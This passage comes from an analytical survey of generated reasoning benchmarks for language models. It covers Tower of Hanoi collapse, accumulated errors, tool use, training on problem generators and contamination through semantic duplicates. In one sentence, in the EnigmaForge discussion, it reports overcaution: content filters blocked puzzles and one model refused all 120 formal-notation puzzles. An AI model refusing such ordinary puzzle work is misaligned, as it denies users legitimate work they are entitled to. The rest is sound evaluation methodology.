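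The study concludes that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's structure, not the length of the output. The experiment is evidence against output limits as the cause, but not against accumulated errors, because an eight-disk puzzle needs 255 correct moves whether the model writes them in one reply or in fifty.

The River Crossing tests used only solvable cases, which satisfy k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1, where N is the number of pairs and k is the number of seats in the boat. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat. This takes only a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, repeated until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so nobody breaks the rule. The routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs.

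The length of the answer can't fully explain the failures. The same model could write nearly 200 correct moves when each one closely resembled the last, but it failed on a 255-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle in which it had to keep track of eight disks. The number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty in the river-crossing puzzles. The hardest had five pairs and a three-seat boat, a combination with very few solutions, while larger groups with a bigger boat were easier.

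Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They justified the second change by saying that larger groups need a bigger boat, which alters the puzzle, but they did not explicitly say that the original cases were impossible. They maintained that their main findings stand because accuracy collapses on puzzles smaller than those they removed.

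Their best argument is that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100, long before the models reached their output limit. But accumulated errors would produce the same pattern. If the first error comes after about 100 moves on average, accuracy is about 99% per move, and the table above then gives a success rate of 8% with eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 actually solved 18.2% with eight disks and collapsed at nine. Nine disks take about twice as many moves, so the same accuracy per move would give a success rate of about 3%, the square of 18.2%.

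A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If these are averages over 25 attempts, a constant error rate would give them standard errors of about 20 and 10 moves, so the difference is a little over twice its standard error. The model may well have had a higher error rate on the larger puzzle, which would fit the fall in thinking tokens. River Crossing is a clearer exception, because the model goes wrong within four moves, too early for the length of the task to be the cause.

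The reply also describes a test at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed, and Shojaee and colleagues infer that random sampling over long answers isn't the cause. However, their test has only one Tower of Hanoi problem of each size, and repeated attempts at temperature zero should be almost identical, so the result amounts to roughly one attempt per size. One failure is unsurprising for a model that normally solves 18% of eight-disk puzzles. Always picking the most likely token also doesn't stop a model from making mistakes.

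An added experiment, meant to show that the models can't follow instructions even on a less famous puzzle, gave them an algorithm for Checker Jumping. It didn't help there either. But the printed pseudocode is a backtracking search that tries every legal move, so the models still had to find the solution themselves. The algorithm supplied for the Tower of Hanoi does determine every move, and it didn't help either, which suggests that the models' trouble on that puzzle was in carrying out the method.

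The central observation still holds that reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably write out a Tower of Hanoi solution for eight to ten disks, even with ample room. The fall in effort on the largest puzzles also seems real, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs did not hold up, and the early failures on that puzzle are specific to particular models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the puzzles with a two-seat boat. The conclusion about generalisable reasoning goes further than the evidence, because a correct method with a 1% error rate would have produced much the same collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi.

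### Other generated benchmarks from 2025

BeyondBench is the broadest of the generated tests from this period. Srivastava and colleagues ran 101 models on 44 tasks, grouped into easy, medium and hard suites. They set a length budget in advance so that problems fit within each model's output limit. The estimated length of the prompt and solution, plus a reserve of 15% of the limit, must not exceed 85% of the limit. If a problem is too long, they cut its size by a fifth and check again.

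For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, this rule alone would allow a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 12,276 tokens at the researchers' estimate of 12 per move. They stop at eight disks to leave room for thinking. Their token budget and their check that every problem has a solution are both worth copying. However, the budget does not address accumulated errors, and it can result in models with different token limits getting problems of different sizes.

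Most open models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more. A small, constant error rate per move can't explain this drop. Six disks take about twice as many moves as five, so a model that solves 90% of five-disk puzzles should still solve about 81% of six-disk ones. In another comparison, on a puzzle with 127 moves, ordinary models made their first error at move 23 and reasoning models at move 89. But on arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues.

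GPT-5 had the highest score on the hard suite, 71.68%, but it was using tools. The table shows how much they mattered there.

| Model | No tools | Running code | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.4% | 61.2% |

Averaged over all three suites, GPT-5 dropped by 16.8 points without tools and GPT-5-nano by 44. This undermines the ranking, because the leaderboard doesn't mark OpenAI's o3, which scored 61.8% on the hard suite, or the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 59.4%, as using tools. If neither did, both outperformed GPT-5 without tools, and the 12-point lead that Srivastava and colleagues report for GPT-5 over the best open model comes from its tools. The last 21 points of GPT-5-nano's drop are also hard to explain. The other tools were a calculator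 and web search, but a model that can run code doesn't need a separate calculator, and search made almost no difference in Srivastava and colleagues' tests.

Their comparison with GSM8K, a fixed set of school mathematics problems, is weak. They write that models scoring above 90% on such benchmarks reach only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks, and infer that the older scores overstate the models' reasoning ability. But the generated tasks come from the hard suite, which includes Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. These aren't equivalent to school word problems, and a model could do worse on them without having memorised anything. A fair comparison would use new problems like those in GSM8K.

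*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it runs the same generators at an easy and a hard setting. Its library has more than 100 generators, built mainly for training. At the hard setting, o3-mini averaged 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3%. From the easy to the hard setting, o3-mini's score fell by 72 points on code tasks, 34 on graphs, 33 on geometry and 26 on algorithms.

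The drop in accuracy on hard problems may mean that models apply solution templates instead of robust strategies, but accumulated errors could also explain the smaller drops. If a model solves 95% of easy problems and the hard ones take six times as many steps, accumulated errors alone would lower its accuracy to 74%. The drop on code, from 95% to 23%, is harder to explain this way because the hard problems would need about 29 times as many steps. The hard settings raise quantities such as the number of points in a graph or letters in a word, so they often make the problem longer as well as harder. Testers would need to count the steps at each setting to know how much of the drop the extra steps don't explain.

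Malek and colleagues, whose altered puzzles were described earlier, also generated tasks that get longer without getting harder. In one, the model counts how often each of several words appears in a passage. In another, it works out which of four sets of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They tested 20 problems per setting.

| Task and setting | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
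| Counting 1 word, short passage | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Counting 6 words, longer passage | 95% | 35% | 30% |
| Logic, formula 4 levels deep | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Logic, formula 12 levels deep | 35% | 35% | 17% |

The counting task was scored leniently, because a model got credit if any of five attempts was right. If all the problems were equally hard, a score of 35% would mean that about 8% of individual attempts succeeded. Even o1 scored below 40% when it had to count three or more words in passages of at least 2,000 words. In the logic task, guessing would score 25%, so the models did little better than chance at twelve levels.

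Malek and colleagues describe such tasks as more tedious rather than more difficult, and name accumulated errors as one cause of the drop in accuracy. They also found that models overlooked facts in long texts, lost track of changing quantities, miscopied long names and guessed when the work got long. Guessing is the most relevant here because a model that guesses has stopped using the procedure, whereas one that miscopies a name still uses it but makes a mistake.

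On a task that asked for the negation of a formula, DeepSeek-R1 scored 15% on the simplest formulas and 82% on some of the most complex. The score on the simplest formulas is below chance, which almost certainly reflects a fault in the format or the marking.

### Newer models and longer tasks

All of those figures are for models from 2025 or earlier. By late 2026, testers needed much longer tasks to find the limits of the best models. *Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) tests AI agents on making scientific discoveries in artificial worlds. A strong model solved most single questions and short investigations, but only 8 of the 14 investigations with eight stages. The benchmark's reference solver solved 13 of those 14.

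The researchers then tried GPT-6.1 Sol on investigations of 12 to 20 stages, using trial problems outside the final benchmark, and it failed. The model either kept working out facts it had forgotten until its budget ran out, or remembered early measurements too imprecisely to answer later questions. The design makes such failures likely, because the agent can see only about the last stage and a half of its history and has a small notebook for everything else. The failures therefore concern memory and planning under tight limits, and don't show that the model couldn't do the individual stages.

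Current models still differ in how well they handle difficulty on shorter problems. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 frontier models on generated stories at five levels of difficulty, in which the model has to discover the question as well as the answer. Most did worse as difficulty rose, but two held up on the hardest level. Some models' content filters blocked the puzzles, and one model refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation. Counting these cases as wrong answers would make them look like failures of reasoning.

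Results on plain execution are mixed. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures of increasing length, some of which needed values from several steps back. Failures often came with missing answers or skipped steps, so arithmetic slips may not explain all of the decline in accuracy. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asks for each move and the resulting position. A tester can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move followed by a mistake in updating the position, which isn't possible with a list of moves alone.

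*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has a model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier results. A single wrong bit would make the answer wrong. The researchers present their result as evidence against the view that compounding errors prevent models from completing such tasks. They made the arithmetic reliable by repeating each basic operation and taking the most common answer.

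A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 196-step task 14% of the time. If it does each step three times and takes the majority answer, and the errors are independent, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and it completes the task 94% of the time. Repetition doesn't give the model a new method, so if it prevents a collapse in accuracy, unreliable execution caused the collapse. A collapse that remains is better evidence that the model lacks a method, though repetition also can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

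### Does running code count as generalising?

Letting a model run code removes most of the errors it makes in carrying out a procedure. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models tried to evaluate generated circuits with many layers. They got about 1% right without tools and 88% with code execution, even counting unfinished answers as failures.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare a model with a student who has to integrate by hand in an exam because the teacher, who already has the answer, wants to know whether the student understands. Programs for their puzzles are also probably in the training data, so a correct program would reveal little. Srivastava and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that recognising when to compute is an important part of solving problems, as it is for people.

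The exam comparison seems to support a narrower conclusion than the one Shojaee and colleagues draw from it. Writing out 1,023 moves by hand is mostly a test of care. If a student could write a correct program but slipped at move 600, most teachers would not think the student lacked understanding. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can give the right algorithm in Python but still make mistakes when it tracks the variables itself.

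A model that writes and runs a correct three-sum program generalises across numbers, even if it has memorised the program as a template. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become informative when the program isn't already known. This seems the right distinction, because it matters whether the model had to work out the procedure, not who or what then carries it out.

A test with tools should therefore change the rules and not just the numbers. For example, the tester could allow Tower of Hanoi disks to move only between neighbouring pegs. The standard program would break this rule, and the shortest solution grows to 3^N − 1 moves. This variant is fairly well known, so a rule invented for the test would be better. Ten disks on three pegs have only 59,049 possible arrangements, so the tester can search them all to check that the new puzzle has a solution.

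Running every task with and without tools would show whether a model lacks the procedure or has it but cannot carry it out reliably. However, a weak model may fail with tools because it uses them poorly, whatever the puzzle. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5 used tools successfully 94% of the time and the small model Qwen2.5-3B only 41%. The tester also has to confirm that the model has no tools in the condition without them, since a commercial service may run code without showing it.

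## Models trained on the problem generator

If a model has been trained on thousands of three-sum problems from one generator, another problem from that generator is new only in its numbers, even with a fresh seed. Several public generators now supply problems for this kind of training.

Two three-sum problems from the same generator at the same settings are nearly always semantic duplicates by Spiesberger and colleagues' standard, because learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Srivastava and colleagues list the ability to generate "semantically equivalent but syntactically new problems" among BeyondBench's guarantees against contamination. Generating such problems protects against exact repeats, but it also produces semantic duplicates.

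### Generators as training data

For reinforcement learning, a generator supplies unlimited problems and its verifier supplies the reward, so developers don't need answers written by people. Stojanovski and colleagues built Reasoning Gym for this purpose. Zeng and colleagues describe their 400 generators as teaching tools. They point out that a sorting program is the better way to get a sorted list, but a model that has to sort without one may learn the reasoning behind it. They adapted many of their tasks from programming contests, changing them so that the model works out the output itself instead of writing code. Scylla tests models in a similar way, and sorting is one of its tasks.

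At least two released models have trained on Reasoning Gym problems. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 136,000 problems, of which 37,000 came from 96 Reasoning Gym tasks. Its accuracy rose by 54.8 percentage points on logic puzzles and by 14 to 25 points in the other four areas tested. Only for logic puzzles did the test problems come from the same library of generators as the training problems. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on a later NVIDIA model, lists Reasoning Gym among 21 training environments.

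Reasoning Gym overlaps with several of the tests described earlier. It includes sorting, knights-and-knaves puzzles, shift ciphers and conversion between number bases. The easy setting of the cipher task allows every shift from 1 to 25, so a model trained on it could get as much practice with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13, which is common online. The base-conversion task covers bases 2 to 16, including base 9, which GPT-4 handled poorly. After such training, the gap between common and rare versions of a task could close just because the model has practised the rare ones.

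Training on a generator could also widen the gap between a model's performance on Scylla's familiar numbers and on its unfamiliar ones. The easy setting for sorting uses numbers between −100 and 100, so training on these might help more with the familiar numbers.

A test problem can even be an exact repeat of a training problem. Stojanovski and colleagues say that Reasoning Gym removes worries about memorisation by "ensuring that no two generated instances are identical", but this can't hold for every task. By default, the prime-factorisation task uses numbers from 2 to 1,000, so it has only 999 different problems. If NVIDIA had used those settings and divided its 37,000 problems evenly among the 96 tasks, the model would have trained on about 385 factorisation problems, and a random test problem would have had about a 32% chance of being one of them.

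### Is practice on the generator real learning?

Srivastava and colleagues think so, and say they designed their benchmark to measure it. This is reasonable up to a point. A model that trains on generated sorting problems and then sorts new lists correctly has learned to sort, and by the definition used here it generalises across lists.

The objection is that training on the generator makes the score less useful for predicting how a model will do on tasks outside the benchmark, which is what most readers want to know. A learner driver who practises on the test route does learn to drive, but passing is weaker evidence that they could cope on other roads. Comparisons between models are affected more, because a model that trained on the generator may outscore a more capable one that didn't. BeyondBench is a public software package, so any developer can use it to produce training problems.

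How much the objection matters depends on how far practice on some tasks transfers to others. Stojanovski and colleagues examined this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on several tasks from one category and testing it on a held-out task from the same category.

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% |
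| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Accuracy rose on every test, but each had only 50 problems, which the researchers ran three times. The gain in games was about five more correct answers out of 150. This is weak evidence for their suggestion that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities.

Transfer between categories sometimes looked larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy from 24% to 53% on algebra and from 1% to 23% on geometry. Some of this gain may come from learning how to present an answer, since a model that starts at 1% could be giving correct answers in a format the verifier can't parse. Training on generated mathematics was also tested on established benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while a similar-sized Llama model's rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%.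 Both gained half a point on GSM8K, well within the margin of error.

So practice on generators can transfer, but by an amount that nobody can read off the score on the generator itself.

### Graph colouring

The most striking gains from this kind of training come from a graph-colouring task, in which the solver must colour each point in a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they call ProRL after its training method, with the model it started from.

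| Graphs | Original model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Original model, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 100% | 100% within 64 |
| Hard | 12% | 96% | 100% within 2,048 |
| 15 points | 10% | 100% | 100% within 512 |
| 20 points | 0% | 88% | 90% within 4,096 |

A model that had memorised individual graphs could not have done this. Whether ProRL learned a method that extends to larger graphs depends on which sizes it trained on, and Wu, Xuan and colleagues say only that it trained on Reasoning Gym data. In Stojanovski and colleagues' published settings, easy graphs have 10 points and three colours, and hard ones have 10 to 20 points and four colours.

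ProRL's 88% on 20-point graphs is impressive evidence of generalisation across sizes if it trained only on the easy setting's 10-point graphs. If it trained on the hard setting, which includes graphs of up to 20 points, the result shows only that the training worked. The easy setting seems more likely for such a small model, but that is a guess. The fall from 100% at 15 points to 88% at 20 doesn't show which setting was used, because larger graphs offer more chances for a mistake in either case.

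NVIDIA also used graph colouring as one of the tasks for monitoring the training. According to *Scaling Up RL*, the developers reset parts of the training process when the monitored scores got worse or stopped improving, and changed other settings at the same time. The graph colouring scores may therefore have influenced how the model was trained.

The original model's 90% in the last column of the table is only weak evidence that it already had a method for colouring these graphs, which training then made reliable, because a model given thousands of attempts can succeed by luck. For example, if a 20-point graph has 30 links and the solver may use four colours, a random colouring satisfies each link with a probability of 3/4, and all 30 with a probability of roughly (3/4)³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600. The chance that at least one of 4,096 random colourings is correct is therefore about 52%. Luck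 can't explain ProRL's 88% on a single attempt.

The training had a quite different effect outside Reasoning Gym. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also gave both models 3,404 questions from benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and other areas, with thousands of attempts at each. ProRL solved 36 that the original model never solved, but failed on 163 that the original had solved at least once. On a single attempt ProRL was clearly better, averaging 65.4% on five mathematics benchmarks against the original's 54.5%. The training seems to have made existing abilities more reliable far more often than it added new ones, with the 20-point graphs among the few exceptions.

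In the study, the original model often wrote answers in a form that Reasoning Gym's verifier would have rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters, while ProRL generally used the expected form. Wu, Xuan and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more formats before comparing the two. NVIDIA's report used the standard verifier, so part of the 54.8-point gain on logic puzzles could come from better formatting. Testers who compare models that have trained on a generator with models that haven't should also allow for differences in formatting.

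### Duplicates that filters can't find

Developers can also train on a test's problems without meaning to. After finding so many semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to measure how a realistic number of them affects a score. They fine-tuned three open models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second version, they replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR puzzles, four per puzzle. Accuracy on 125 other MuSR puzzles, which had no duplicates in the training data, was 10 to 11 points higher after the second version than after the first.

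This is the relevant comparison for a generator, whose test problems are always new to the model. General similarity doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its training data that most resembled MuSR puzzles but weren't duplicates, its accuracy barely changed.

The size of the effect is less certain. About half of Olmo 3's gain over the ordinary training arose because accuracy fell late in the ordinary run. The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples is an estimate for MBPP, the set of Python exercises, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Applying that rate to each of 125 puzzles meant that 5% of the training examples were MuSR puzzles. In real data the share could be lower, since one simple exercise can duplicate several test questions. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, most kinds of duplicate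 had little effect, and the most heavily altered kind lowered accuracy by about 9 points.

Filters offer little protection. Spiesberger and colleagues combined all the standard filters they tried and removed 11% of the duplicates of CodeForces problems and 0.6% of those of MBPP problems. Most of these filters look for shared strings of text or code, so they would do no better with a generator that changes the numbers and names every time. The researchers even found exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, an error that Olmo 3's developers have since fixed. They could find the copies only because that data is public. Their search didn't cover the newest training environments, where generated problems are most likely to be.

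For most commercial models, a tester has to rely on what the developer discloses. A mention of Reasoning Gym in a technical report is useful, but the tester also needs to know which tasks and settings the developer used.

### Ways to keep a test untrained

The simplest remedy is to keep the generator private. This works only if the task is unusual, because a developer can easily write their own generator for a familiar task such as three-sum without seeing the tester's. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the generator for mislabelled tasks, impossible puzzles or faulty marking, all of which have turned up in published tests. The task may not stay private for long anyway, because testing a commercial model reveals the problems to the company that runs it.

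A tester can also publish most of the tasks and hold back whole families of them, as Stojanovski and colleagues did on a small scale. A good score on an untrained family is much stronger evidence of transfer than a good score on new seeds. But it is hard to decide where a family ends. Two-sum and three-sum are different tasks, but training on one very probably helps with the other, so a tester should hold back both or neither. Holding back families also reduces the variety of the public training set, and an outside tester can't stop a developer from building the missing tasks independently.

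Developers who train on a generator can reserve some settings for testing. They might train on graphs with 10 points and test on graphs with 15 and 20, or train on one random half of the four-digit numbers and test on the other. This takes little effort, but the developer has to publish the settings, and the result covers only the setting that changed. The easy and hard settings in Reasoning Gym can overlap, so they are not a ready-made split. For sorting, the list lengths are separate, at 3 to 10 numbers and 50 to 100. But for addition, the easy setting has 2 to 6 terms and the hard one has 5 to 8, so training on the easy setting would include some of the hard lengths.

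The most demanding remedy is to change the problem so that the practised method fails. For example, the task could be to find three numbers in the list 12, 68, 85, 47, 31, 90, 54, 23 that add up to 170, with no two next to each other. A standard three-sum routine that tries triples from left to right stops at 12, 68 and 90, which is wrong because 12 and 68 are neighbours. The only correct answer is 85, 31 and 54.

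*ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) does this systematically with programming problems. In one example, a program has to answer many questions about the sum of part of a list. If the list never changes, the program can store running totals and answer each question with one subtraction. If numbers can change between questions, one change may alter all the later totals, so the program needs a different structure, such as a tree of partial sums.

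They applied ten kinds of change to 300 contest problems and had a language model write the new versions. They kept a variant only if its text was not too close to the original, the original solution failed on it, and a new solution was fast enough and agreed with a brute-force check on small inputs. Of 1,212 candidates, 598 passed. They then asked seven models for code, first directly and then with an instruction to reason before writing it.

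| Model | Original problems | Variants | Variants, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3% | 44.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5% | 55.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 45.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.0% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 55.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5% | 56.5% | 74.1% |

Without the instruction to reason first, the first five models averaged 85.1% on the originals and 53.6% on the variants, and the two newer models fell by an average of 33 points. Reasoning first recovered much of the loss for four of the seven models, so the scores without reasoning probably overstate how badly these models adapt.

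The size of the drop is also uncertain because Song and colleagues give GPT-4o's accuracy on the variants as 39.6%, 50.0% and 72.7% in different tables. The highest figure seems to come from a pilot set of 11 problems, on which GPT-4o shows no drop and the first five models fall by an average of only 16 points. Several other percentages, including all five for the older models in the last column above, are also multiples of one-eleventh. The two newer models attempted 52 problems each.

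A drop also doesn't have to mean memorisation, because many of the variants need a more advanced algorithm and so are harder. The study has two better pieces of evidence for memorisation. The researchers read 400 of GPT-4o's failed programs and found that 42% used the algorithm for the original problem, while only 9% failed because of ordinary programming bugs. They also compared problems by year. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the originals from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024, while its accuracy on the variants hardly changed, at 44.2% and 40.7%. If newer problems were just harder, their variants should have become harder too. The gap between originals and variants shrank by 15 points over those years, which is a fair estimate of how much GPT-4o benefited from older problems being more widely exposed. The 23 points that remain for 2024 could be mostly due to difficulty, although Song and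 colleagues attribute the whole gap to memorisation.

Showing GPT-5.4 the original problem and its solution raised its accuracy on the variants from 55.8% to 70.7%, but it also raised the share of failures that reused the old algorithm from 19% to 28%. Training on a generator might have a similar effect, because practice on the standard task could help in general but also make a model more likely to give the standard answer where it no longer applies.

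This remedy takes the most work, because each variant needs a new solution and a brute-force check, and half the candidates fail. The protection is also temporary, since the 598 variants become a static benchmark once they are public. Song and colleagues have released their code, so developers can use the same ten kinds of change to generate training problems.
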